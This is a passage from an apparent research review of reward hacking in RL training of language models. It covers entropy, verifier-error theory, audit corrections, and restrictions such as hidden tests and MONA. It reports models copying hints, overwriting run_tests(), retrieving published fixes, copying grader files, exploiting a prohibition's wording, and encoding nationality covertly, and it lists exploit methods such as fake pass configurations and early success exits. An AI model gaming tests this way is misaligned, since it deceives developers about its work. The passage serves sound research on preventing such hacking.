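| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | −2.2% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | −1.0% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | −0.6% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | −0.3% |

Wu and colleagues call this limit an invisible leash because training mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions the starting model could already reach. The rare gains beyond it came mainly from tasks where the starting model already produced the parts of a solution but seldom combined them, or where it failed to follow the required answer format.

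A controlled comparison supports the view that the training method causes the losses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data, once by imitation of example answers and once by reinforcement learning with DAPO. Imitation raised pass@256 from 78.2 to 81.8 per cent on OlympiadBench and from 63.2 to 66.9 per cent on Minerva Math, while DAPO lowered it to 72.9 and 55.1 per cent. On the two AIME sets, however, DAPO raised pass@256, by one problem on one set and two on the other.

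The counts probably overstate the loss of real ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If one response in a hundred ended in a random guess, 8,192 responses would contain about 82 guesses, with an 8 per cent chance that at least one was right. If one was right, training that eliminated guessing would appear to have lost a solution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k does not measure whether the reasoning behind an answer is correct.

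These losses also don't directly measure how much capability restraint removes. ProRL loosened clipping and periodically reset the KL reference, partly to sustain exploration, but its model still lost solutions. Longer training also made the loss worse in another 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Wu and colleagues trained with DAPO. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0 per cent at the start to 86.1 at step 90 and 79.7 at step 300. Stopping that run earlier, which is one form of restraint, would have left the model able to solve more problems within 256 attempts.

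### When lower entropy costs little

Some researchers have improved models by deliberately reducing entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues that trained models for low entropy and reported substantial gains without checking answers. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested rewards for certainty on programming, the rewards also helped briefly before most of the models began to collapse.

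Making a model more certain helps if its most likely answer is usually right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training squares the odds of each. A correct answer with a probability of 60 per cent rises to 69, but one at 40 per cent falls to 31. Average accuracy improves if the model starts out mostly right on most problems, but it becomes even less likely to solve the problems it mostly got wrong.

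Chen, Li and colleagues separated entropy from correctness by assigning rewards by coin toss, so correct and incorrect responses were equally likely to earn them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell during this training when clipping was used. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy on MATH500 often improved. A version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved even with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150.

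Results also depended on how hard the problems were. When the researchers switched to harder AIME problems, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model still improved early in training, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated and made little progress over 20 passes through the data. Falling entropy alone therefore can't have caused the gains. It may help a strong model on easy problems and make a weaker one settle on wrong answers.

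Jin, Gao and colleagues tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy before training, then used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below that level. Entropy dropped at first, recovered and then fluctuated around the starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run whose entropy collapsed. The exchange of entropy for accuracy that Cui and colleagues describe therefore occurs in runs without entropy control, and a developer can avoid it.

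Across the runs, the relation between entropy and performance varied with the test. On LiveCodeBench, which was outside the training domain, entropy had a correlation of −0.89 with average accuracy, so runs with lower entropy tended to write better programs. On instruction following, the correlation was +0.63. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.15 to +0.42, but the correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five, from 0.13 to 0.59. In mathematics, then, higher entropy was more consistently associated with success over many attempts than with success on a single attempt.

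In these experiments, low entropy also made the model overconfident. After GRPO, it assigned higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which pushes entropy down, made the overconfidence worse. A developer who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check would be less able to pick out the wrong ones, even if accuracy stayed the same.

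### Errors, phrasing and methods

Total entropy predicts performance poorly partly because it combines kinds of variety that differ greatly in value, such as variety in phrasing and variety in method. Suppose a model has 16 equally likely responses to a problem. Eight are wrong, and the other eight use two correct methods, each phrased four ways. The entropy of the complete responses is log 16, or 2.77. One training run leaves both correct methods with two phrasings each, and another leaves one correct method with four phrasings. Both runs end with an entropy of 1.39 and perfect accuracy on this problem, but the model that kept both methods can still try the other if one fails on a related problem.

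Yu and colleagues give an exact formula for the first part of this division. If *p* is the probability of success,

*H*(responses) = *H*(success or failure) + *p* × *H*(successful responses) + (1 − *p*) × *H*(failed responses)

They then divide the entropy of valid successful responses into variety between methods and variety in how the model carries out each one. Losing failed responses is ordinary learning, and losing alternative phrasings does little harm, but losing methods can leave the model without an approach it might need elsewhere.

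The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems with six algorithms. Across the algorithms, higher entropy did not consistently go with higher or lower accuracy. Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 runs, and in 10 of the 12 the difference was clear when they compared responses to the same questions. High entropy may therefore partly reflect a model that is still making many mistakes.

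Measuring only the variety of final answers can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. They interpret the fall as a loss of variety, but most mathematics problems have only one correct answer, so answer entropy also falls when a model replaces scattered wrong answers with the right one, even if it can still reach that answer by several methods.

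Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by their main strategy and had people audit the grouping. They calculated the effective number of methods as e^*H*, where *H* is the entropy over methods. Two equally common methods count as 2, but as about 1.4 if one accounts for 90 per cent of solutions. Every trained model with a reportable result had fewer effective methods than its starting model, retaining between 84 and almost 100 per cent of that model's number.

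Models that retained more methods generally had higher pass@64 on MATH500, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. These correlations are suggestive at best, because they come from only six and five trained models respectively. Retention was less closely tied to accuracy on a single answer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO kept slightly fewer methods than GRPO (88.8 against 89.6 per cent) but scored higher on MATH500 (77.2 against 71.8 per cent).

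### Stating the price of a restraint

Yu and colleagues also provide the comparison closest to a deliberate restraint on exploration. One of their six algorithms, GTPO, is designed partly to limit entropy growth, and it drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. In the table, accuracy at one attempt is measured with the model always choosing its most likely next token.

| Model and test | GRPO | GTPO | Difference |
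|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, five benchmarks, one attempt | 24.4 | 24.0 | −0.4 |
| 3B, MATH500, one attempt | 63.8 | 61.0 | −2.8 |
| 3B, MATH500, pass@64 | 93.0 | 85.6 | −7.4 |
| 7B, five benchmarks, one attempt | 31.7 | 31.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, MATH500, one attempt | 71.8 | 71.0 | −0.8 |
| 7B, MATH500, pass@64 | 93.0 | 89.6 | −3.4 |

With one attempt per problem, the losses are small enough to be due to chance. On 500 problems, the difference between two scores near 64 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent. The 7.4-point loss at pass@64 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. Still, each result comes from one training run, and GTPO differs from GRPO in more than its effect on entropy.

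A useful report of the capability loss would therefore name the restraint and give the points lost at pass@1 and at a fixed large *k*. For example, a developer might report that lowering the training temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 reduced pass@1 by one point and pass@64 by five. The two runs should have the same number of rollouts and the same temperature at test time, and repeating them several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

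Which loss matters more depends on how people will use the model. Pass@1 matters most to someone who asks for one answer, while a high pass@64 helps someone who can check many candidate programs or proofs. A high pass@64 also helps a developer planning another round of reinforcement learning, because training can reward only solutions the model samples.

The test problems should also be new to the model and different from its training tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen-Math models had seen MATH500 problems before, so remembered answers could hide a loss of reasoning ability. AIME 2025 appeared after the data cutoff of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained, but its 30 problems are too few to detect a loss of one or two points. Combining problems from several recent competitions would give a more precise estimate.

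Finally, the check used to measure lost capability has to reject exploits. Suppose an unrestrained model passes 70 per cent of the training tests, but 15 of those 70 points come from exploits, while a restrained model passes 60 per cent without exploits. The restrained model scores 10 points lower on the training verifier but 5 points higher on a secure check, where the unrestrained model's score falls to 55 per cent.

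## Why a general restraint cannot tell exploits from solutions

Besides its four stated premises, the case for restraint assumes that narrowing exploration suppresses exploits more than it suppresses solutions. If it slows both equally, a developer could get much the same result by training for fewer steps. Two earlier results, both cases of a more general limit, cast doubt on this assumption. Lowering the temperature makes an exploit and an equally rare solution rarer by the same factor, and the optimum under a KL penalty leaves the hack share on each prompt unchanged.

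### One training record, two situations

Suppose two teams train identical copies of a model to write a function *f* with *f*(1) = 2, *f*(2) = 4 and *f*(3) = 8, and the verifier checks only those three values. The first team wants powers of two, so *f*(4) should be 16. The second wants the largest number of regions into which *n* circles can divide a plane, *n*² − *n* + 2, so *f*(4) should be 14. A program that computes either function passes. The powers-of-two program is a correct solution for the first team and an exploit for the second, and the reverse is true of the circles program.

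If both teams use the same random numbers, the two runs produce the same responses, rewards and updates. The runs differ only in what each team intended, and definitions of reward hacking, such as the one in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), depend on that intent.

Suppose the model writes the powers-of-two program 60 per cent of the time, the circles program 20 per cent and one failing program 20 per cent, and both teams lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5. If each program counts as a single choice, the shares become 82, 9 and 9 per cent. The first team, which wants the powers-of-two program, now gets more correct answers and less than half as many exploits. The second team, which wants the circles program, gets more exploits and less than half as many correct answers. A person reading a fuller prompt would know which program was intended, but a temperature setting rescales token probabilities in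 the same way whatever the prompt means.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used a similar swap to prove a general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They considered agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one, and paired each possible environment with a mirror image. If the true reward is *r* in one environment, it is 1 − *r* in the other, and the errors differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore loses in one environment any true reward it gains in the other. If the errors can take any form, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

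### Correct, exploiting and rejected responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin, September 2026) applies this reasoning to training language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper's verifier is fixed and gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, so each response is correct, an exploit (incorrect but accepted) or rejected.

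A fixed verifier is a reasonable model of a test suite. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that the suites used as rewards for code accept the same wrong programs every time. Assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct response is less realistic, but it makes the acceptance rate equal to the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an exploit.

Moya and colleagues also replace ordinary training steps with gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This removes sampling noise and guarantees that the acceptance rate never falls, but the share of all responses that are correct can still fall. Suppose acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises from 25 to 50 per cent, correct responses fall from 45 to 40 per cent of all responses.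 If the hack share rises only to 40 per cent, correct responses rise to 48 per cent. Reward hacking begins when the growing hack share removes more correct responses than higher acceptance adds.

### Two forces behind the hack share

Let *p* be the acceptance rate and *q* the hack share. For each group of responses, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that group more likely. Then

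rate of change of log(exploits / correct) = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(*s*ₑ − *s*ᶜ)·(*s*ᶜ − *s*ʳ) + *q*‖*s*ₑ − *s*ᶜ‖²]

where e, c and r stand for exploits, correct responses and rejected ones. The hack share grows when the sum in the square brackets is positive. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) affects only the speed, which is greatest when half the responses pass.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. Suppose rejected programs are mostly long and unfinished, correct ones are shorter, and exploits are shorter still. Training the model to finish its programs then also moves it towards exploits. If exploits are instead the longest responses, leakage is negative and acts to make them less likely.

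The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

The researchers tested the formula on an artificial problem with 8 prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. Acceptance began at two-thirds in every run. The leakage and bias figures below follow from their formulas for the start of training.

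| Starting hack share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | falls |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rises briefly, then falls |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rises |

The three runs that start with a 30 per cent hack share differ only in their rejected responses. Correctness keeps rising in one and falls in the other two, so a developer can't predict the outcome from the starting hack share alone. The developer would also need correctness labels to calculate either term.

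### Three things the record cannot guarantee

Moya and colleagues then prove three limits on what a developer could do with the complete training record. They define the record to include every prompt, response and reward, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. Its only information about correctness comes from the verifier's decisions.

- **Detection.** Compare a situation in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are exploits. The records are the same, so an alarm that goes off in 30 per cent of runs with exploits also goes off in 30 per cent of runs without any.
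- **Identification.** Even if the developer knows that exploits exist, swapping the labels of all accepted responses leaves the record unchanged. For any accepted response, a method that guesses its label is wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.
- **Selective control.** Reducing exploits without reducing correct responses requires opposite changes in the two situations, and any correction based on the record makes the same change in both.

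Randomizing the correction or adapting it during training doesn't help, because neither depends on which situation is real. The third proof formally covers corrections added to the gradient, but the swap also works for a lower temperature or a smaller group, since those settings don't depend on correctness either.

Regularization falls under the third limit for the same reason. A KL penalty depends on the current model and the reference model. If the divergence between them is 0.02, the probability of any group of responses can have changed by at most 10 percentage points, whether the responses are correct or exploits. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization depends on how steeply the verifier's reward changes with the weights. If a verifier accepted everything, the gradient would be zero and the method would change nothing, however many responses were wrong.

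The artificial problem shows the conflict directly. Moya and colleagues trained with gradient regularization at four strengths. They scored each run twice, swapping which of the two accepted groups counted as correct and which as exploits. The table gives the share of recorded times when exploits were falling but correct responses were not.

| Strength of regularization | First labelling | Swapped labelling |
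|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | over 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | under 25% | 0% |

A stronger penalty changed which labelling benefited, and at no recorded time did both benefit.

### A language model that learned to copy a hint

Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a digit puzzle to see whether the same pattern appears with ordinary GRPO. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The verifier checks only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Each prompt also contains a hint with a correct last pair but at least one wrong digit earlier, so copying the hint gives a wrong answer that passes.

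Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each. Acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs followed this pattern, as did five more from a different fine-tuning mixture. The model already copied the hint in more than half of its accepted responses at the start. The experiment therefore shows how an established exploit spreads, but not how long a rare one takes to appear.

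### Correcting the updates with audits

An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct. In the opening example, an audit of the circles program would return "wrong" in the first situation and "correct" in the second, so one audit label is enough to make the two records differ.

Moya and colleagues use these labels in a method they call projected audit correction. Each round of training goes as follows:

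1. The model produces its responses and the verifier scores them as usual.
2. The developer audits each accepted response with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
3. Each exploit found counts for more than one, to stand in for those missed. With one audit in four, it counts as four.
4. From these exploits, the program estimates the direction in which the weights would have to move to make exploits more likely.
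5. It removes the part of that direction that would also change the acceptance rate. This is the projection.
6. It makes the ordinary GRPO update and then moves the weights the opposite way along what remains.

The projection matters because every accepted response is either correct or an exploit. If a correction reduces the rate of exploits without changing the acceptance rate, the rate of correct responses must rise by the same amount.

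In an example model with only two weights, the gradient of acceptance is (1, 0) and the gradient of the exploit probability is (0.6, 0.8). Projection reduces the second to (0, 0.8). A small step of size λ against it lowers exploits by 0.64λ and raises correct responses by the same amount. Without projection, the step lowers exploits by λ but raises correct responses by only 0.4λ, because acceptance falls by 0.6λ. The ordinary update, (1, 0), raises exploits by 0.6 on the same scale, so the projected correction reduces exploits overall only if λ is above about 0.94. The theorem likewise requires the correction to outweigh the push towards exploits from the verifier's reward.

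On the digit puzzle, the correction reversed the outcome.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | one in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | one in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

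Auditing everything took an average of 292.6 audits per run, and auditing one in four took 72.0. Projection made the model improve sooner. With full auditing, it was 85.0 per cent correct after five rounds with projection and 65.6 per cent without. The unprojected version was about as good by the end, so most of the improvement came from the correctness labels.

The method did much worse in a harder test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried it on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test, starting from a model that already exploited the test in about a quarter of its rollouts. The original rule made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimiser. With 28 per cent of accepted responses audited, exploits rose to 64.8 per cent of rollouts over the last ten of 40 steps. Without projection, they fell to 15.2 per cent. The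 correction doesn't remove the verifier's reward, so every GRPO update still reinforces exploits, and here the correction was too weak to offset this. Each figure comes from a single run, and the adapted rule lacks the original's guarantees.

The same researchers found it better to audit the groups with the fewest accepted responses first, because an exploit gets its largest advantage when few other responses in its group pass. They also changed the reward for exploits they caught. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, if a group's only accepted responses are exploits, cutting their reward from 3.5 to the 0.5 that failing programs earn for compiling leaves the group with no learning signal. Cutting it to −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, pushes the model away from the exploits as strongly as the original reward would have pushed it towards them.

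Targeted audits of a third of accepted responses removed nearly all exploits within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing randomly chosen groups with the same penalty left exploits at 36 to 52 per cent of rollouts, close to the 53 per cent without audits. All these runs already sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and had a weak KL penalty, which had not stopped exploits from spreading. The audits reduced capability only slightly, and on new Countdown-Code problems the targeted method scored within about two points of a full audit. But when the researchers audited only a tenth of accepted LeetCode responses, exploits remained above 40 per cent.

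### What designers already know

All three limits concern guarantees that hold for every way of labelling the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues state that a monitor or a penalty may still succeed on a particular task. Designers usually know more about correctness than the theorem assumes. They may know that exploits tend to be short, or that a solution never needs to edit the test file. Such knowledge can rule out the swapped situation on which the proofs depend.

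A short response may be an exploit or an elegant solution. Editing a test file is cheating if the task is to repair a program, but not if the task is to update old tests. In the LeetCode run that Li, Wang and colleagues left without audits, 98 per cent of the final responses defined their own run_tests(), the function that the exploit overwrites. About 37 per cent of all responses defined it and also contained a correct program, and no response without it contained one. A rule that rejected every response defining run_tests() would therefore have rejected all the correct programs. A developer might still want that rule to stop the habit, but defining run_tests() doesn't by itself distinguish an exploit from a solution.

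The model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal an exploit. According to *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a model may take a shortcut while writing a plausible explanation that conceals it.

Changing the task often gives stronger evidence. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels exploits by removing the loophole and checking whether the response still passes, or by replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model now fails. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* applies a similar test during training, on problems where models must infer a general rule from labelled examples but often list each example's label instead. A verifier that checked only the original examples induced these shortcuts, while one that also required the answer to hold on a logically equivalent version of the problem eliminated them. A single extra test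 of *f*(4) would distinguish the two teams in the opening example, since one would write 16 and the other 14.

In practice, developers combine several measures against reward hacking. For the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they graded each submitted code change in a separate environment, removed later changes from the project's history, and had a judge model examine submissions that passed. Each measure depends on a belief about which routes to a passing grade are illegitimate.

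### When a general restraint can work

A general restraint can also succeed because of a fact about the task. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that collects all the options whose observed reward is above a threshold and picks one at random, instead of taking the highest. This restraint, called quantilisation, uses nothing but the observed reward. If at most a fraction *c* of all options have a false reward, high rewards are plentiful and the agent can keep any option it chooses, the average loss is at most

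1 − (1 − √*c*)²

of the maximum reward. For *c* = 0.001 that is about 6 per cent.

They also tested the quantilising agent in a small gridworld where one tile falsely showed the highest reward. A standard learning agent settled on that tile and earned almost no true reward. With four real goals, the quantilising agent averaged 0.77 per step out of a possible 0.9. With only one real goal, the same threshold gave 0.05, and the best threshold they tried gave 0.38. The restraint worked when good options outnumbered the false one, but in a hard programming problem the exploit may be the only response that passes.

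Gradient regularization also depends on exploits being at sharper peaks of the reward than solutions are, and a lower temperature depends on exploits being rarer than solutions to begin with. The theorem implies that no restraint is guaranteed to favour solutions without such assumptions, and that the training record alone can't confirm them, though they may be true. A developer who sees the reward rise more slowly under restraint can't tell from that whether the lost reward came from exploits.

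Steering, by contrast, uses information that would be different if the exploit were the intended solution. This information may be a label for a single response, a rule about which actions are never legitimate, a second test with different weaknesses or a monitor's verdict. It doesn't have to identify every exploit, as the partial audits show, but its errors have to be limited. Everitt and colleagues give a condition for one kind of error. If at most *q* sources of information can be wrong, the majority of more than 2*q* sources will be right, so three sources are enough if only one can be wrong. Three judges that miss the same exploits would not meet this condition, and training could push the model towards those exploits.

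The same kind of information can test the hidden premise. Suppose a developer audits 200 accepted responses from a restrained run and 200 from an unrestrained one, and finds that 15 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are hacks. The difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. From these shares and the two acceptance rates, the developer can work out how many exploits and how many solutions the restraint removed. But this takes 400 audits, more than five times as many as the partial correction used on the digit puzzle, and the developer could have used them to steer the training directly.

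## Restricting the actions a model can take

An action restriction makes an exploit impossible, or stops it from affecting the grade, without limiting the rest of the search, so the developer can keep the temperature high and the clipping loose. A penalty leaves the exploit available but lowers the reward for a response that uses it.

The difference is visible in the advantages. In the earlier group of sixteen programs, one solves a hard problem, one rewrites the tests, and the rest compile but fail. The penalty here lowers a detected exploit's reward from 3.5 to −2.5, while a failing program still earns 0.5.

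| Treatment of the exploit | Solution | Exploit | Each failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Restriction | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Penalty | +2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |

The penalty discourages the exploit more strongly, but only if the developer detects it. A restriction requires the developer to know which action to block, but not to judge individual responses.

A model can ignore a prohibition in its prompt without being blocked or penalised. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) evaluates agents on 89 command-line tasks in which they can access the tests and the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 15.9 per cent of its runs under one prompt, but none of 88 runs when told not to read the folder containing those files. GLM-5.2, given the same prohibition, reasoned that it could still run the folder's scripts because the prompt only ruled out reading them.

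### Matching restrictions to exploits

Making the test files read-only is the simplest restriction for a coding task, but it stops none of the three pytest exploits that Hu and colleagues studied, because none of them changes the existing test files. The table pairs those three and some other common exploits with restrictions that would stop them.

| Exploit | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Editing a test so that it passes | Read-only tests, or grading with the original copy |
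| Adding a configuration file that reports failures as passes | Grading in a fresh environment that takes only the solution file |
| Exiting with a success code before any test can fail | A separate grading process that counts completed tests |
| Returning an object that equals everything | A separate process that compares plain text or numbers |
| Writing the visible tests' answers into the program | Hidden tests |
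| Copying the published fix | Blocked network access and no later project history |

Developers can also limit an agent's tools or permissions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes software that checks some tool calls before they run and blocks attempts to fetch existing solutions or hidden tests. The agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can continue the task.

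Tighter permissions can hinder honest work. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) acknowledges that full administrator rights make it easier for agents to hack, but recommends granting them anyway, because an agent without them wastes time on permissions. Instead of restricting permissions, it proposes keeping the tests out of the environment until just before they run.

### Open, read-only and hidden tests

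*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how access to tests affects cheating. It altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told models to follow the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same input. The larger of its two task sets has 349 tasks in each version, drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects.

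| Access to tests | Cheating on the impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | GPT-5: 54% (conflicting), 76% (one-off) | Normal |
| Read-only | No edited tests, but other methods remain | Close to normal |
| Hidden | Near zero for all models tested | Lower |

Making tests read-only helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing them. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that recognised particular tests, counted how often a function had been called, or redefined what "equal" means, and read-only files prevent none of these methods.

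Hiding the tests stops a model from tailoring its program to them, but also removes information that a legitimate solution may need. OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped using a version of SWE-bench describes a task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement never mentioned. GPT-5.2 supplied it because it recalled the project's release notes. A program that met every stated requirement could still have failed, and in training it would have earned the same reward as an incorrect one.

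One compromise is to hide only some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for cheating on programming problems, withholds a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and lets the agent view and edit the rest. A program that just lists the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. However, using the hidden tests alongside a language-model judge did little to improve the detection of cheating.

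Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of submissions. Allowing several, with feedback on failed tests, raised average success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent. Allowing only one would therefore reduce cheating by five percentage points and success on the original tasks by three.

For some models, adding an action worked better than removing one. When the models could stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, with a fairly small drop in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating changed much less.

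These rates come from finished models on tasks with no honest solution, so they don't predict how often a model in training would cheat on solvable problems. When Wong and colleagues trained models on LeetCode problems, those trained with the loophole removed did far better than those trained with the loophole open and a simple monitor penalty.

### Blocking access to finished answers

Restricting a model's sources of information can lead it to solve tasks honestly when it would otherwise have used an exploit. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the coding tools company Cursor, tested models on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to published fixes. The restricted version replaced each project's history with a single entry and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and from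 74.7 to 54.0 per cent for Cursor's own Composer 2.5.

An auditing model classified 63 per cent of Opus's successes in the open version as having retrieved the fix. Retrieval would then account for about 55 of its 87 percentage points, and its own work for the other 32. If it kept those 32 in the restricted version, the other 41 points of its score there came from problems whose fixes it had previously looked up, so it could solve about three-quarters of those problems itself. With the restriction, training would reinforce these solutions instead of the searches.

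The scores may also have fallen partly because the restriction blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain notes that broad access is part of the task in some evaluations, and recommends the restriction only for benchmarks built from public projects whose bugs already have published fixes.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that restrictions had almost no effect on task success in longer tasks, such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. Its restricted version combined four changes: less access to files, stricter boundaries around the grader, checks on each step, and randomised intermediate results. Across 13 models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, a difference well within chance. Stricter boundaries alone cut exploits by 41.5 per cent and reduced file access alone by 36.9 per cent, both much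 less than the four changes together.

In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file left over from the grader and copied the answers from it, using only two calls. With the folder containing that file removed, o3 searched the log to find the entries.

The benchmark accepts correct answers even if they were copied, so the success rates include some exploits. If every exploiting run had succeeded, the rate of success without exploits would have been 76.7 per cent in the open version and 82.0 per cent in the restricted one. The true gain is probably smaller than that difference, but success without exploits may have improved even though the total success rates are nearly identical.

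### Removing the reward for multi-step exploits

Closing files and networks doesn't help if each action looks acceptable and only the whole plan is an exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this case at Google DeepMind. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves every action available but restricts which plans training can reinforce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

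credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

where *t* is the last step. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and earns a reward of 0.9 for any set of valid tests. Easy tests let its program earn 1.0, while thorough ones let it earn only 0.6. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer easy tests. An overseer who also valued thoroughness would give the agent a reason to prefer thorough tests.

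Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program graded on them. Ordinary training led to easy tests and a high measured reward, but poor results on separate, high-quality tests. MONA had a lower measured reward and did better on the separate tests in runs with ten random seeds per method.
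- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
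- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent in a gridworld earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. With MONA, the agent delivered one box as intended.

In the programming environment, MONA and ordinary training both sampled multi-step exploits, but only ordinary training reinforced them. MONA can therefore prevent this kind of hacking without narrowing exploration.

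The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model in the loan task, the hidden signals returned. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible, which takes more knowledge than checking a result.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognise. The researchers' example is "Move 37" in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. It also doesn't stop exploits that fit in a single step, such as listing the expected outputs in the program. In the LeetCode environment, where the whole response is one step, MONA would still fully reward the run_tests() exploit. In January 2025, the researchers advised developers to improve monitoring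 first and to keep MONA for more capable systems.

### When editing tests is part of the job

Some tasks require an action that a restriction would remove, such as editing tests. Suppose a shop's program gives a 10 per cent discount on orders above £100, and an agent must extend it to orders of exactly £100. An existing test checks that such an order costs £100. A correct change lowers the cost to £90, so the agent has to update the test.

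The table shows sixteen possible rollouts and how they fare under three ways of grading.

| What the agent does | Rollouts | Agent's version of the tests | Original tests, read-only | Developer's updated tests |
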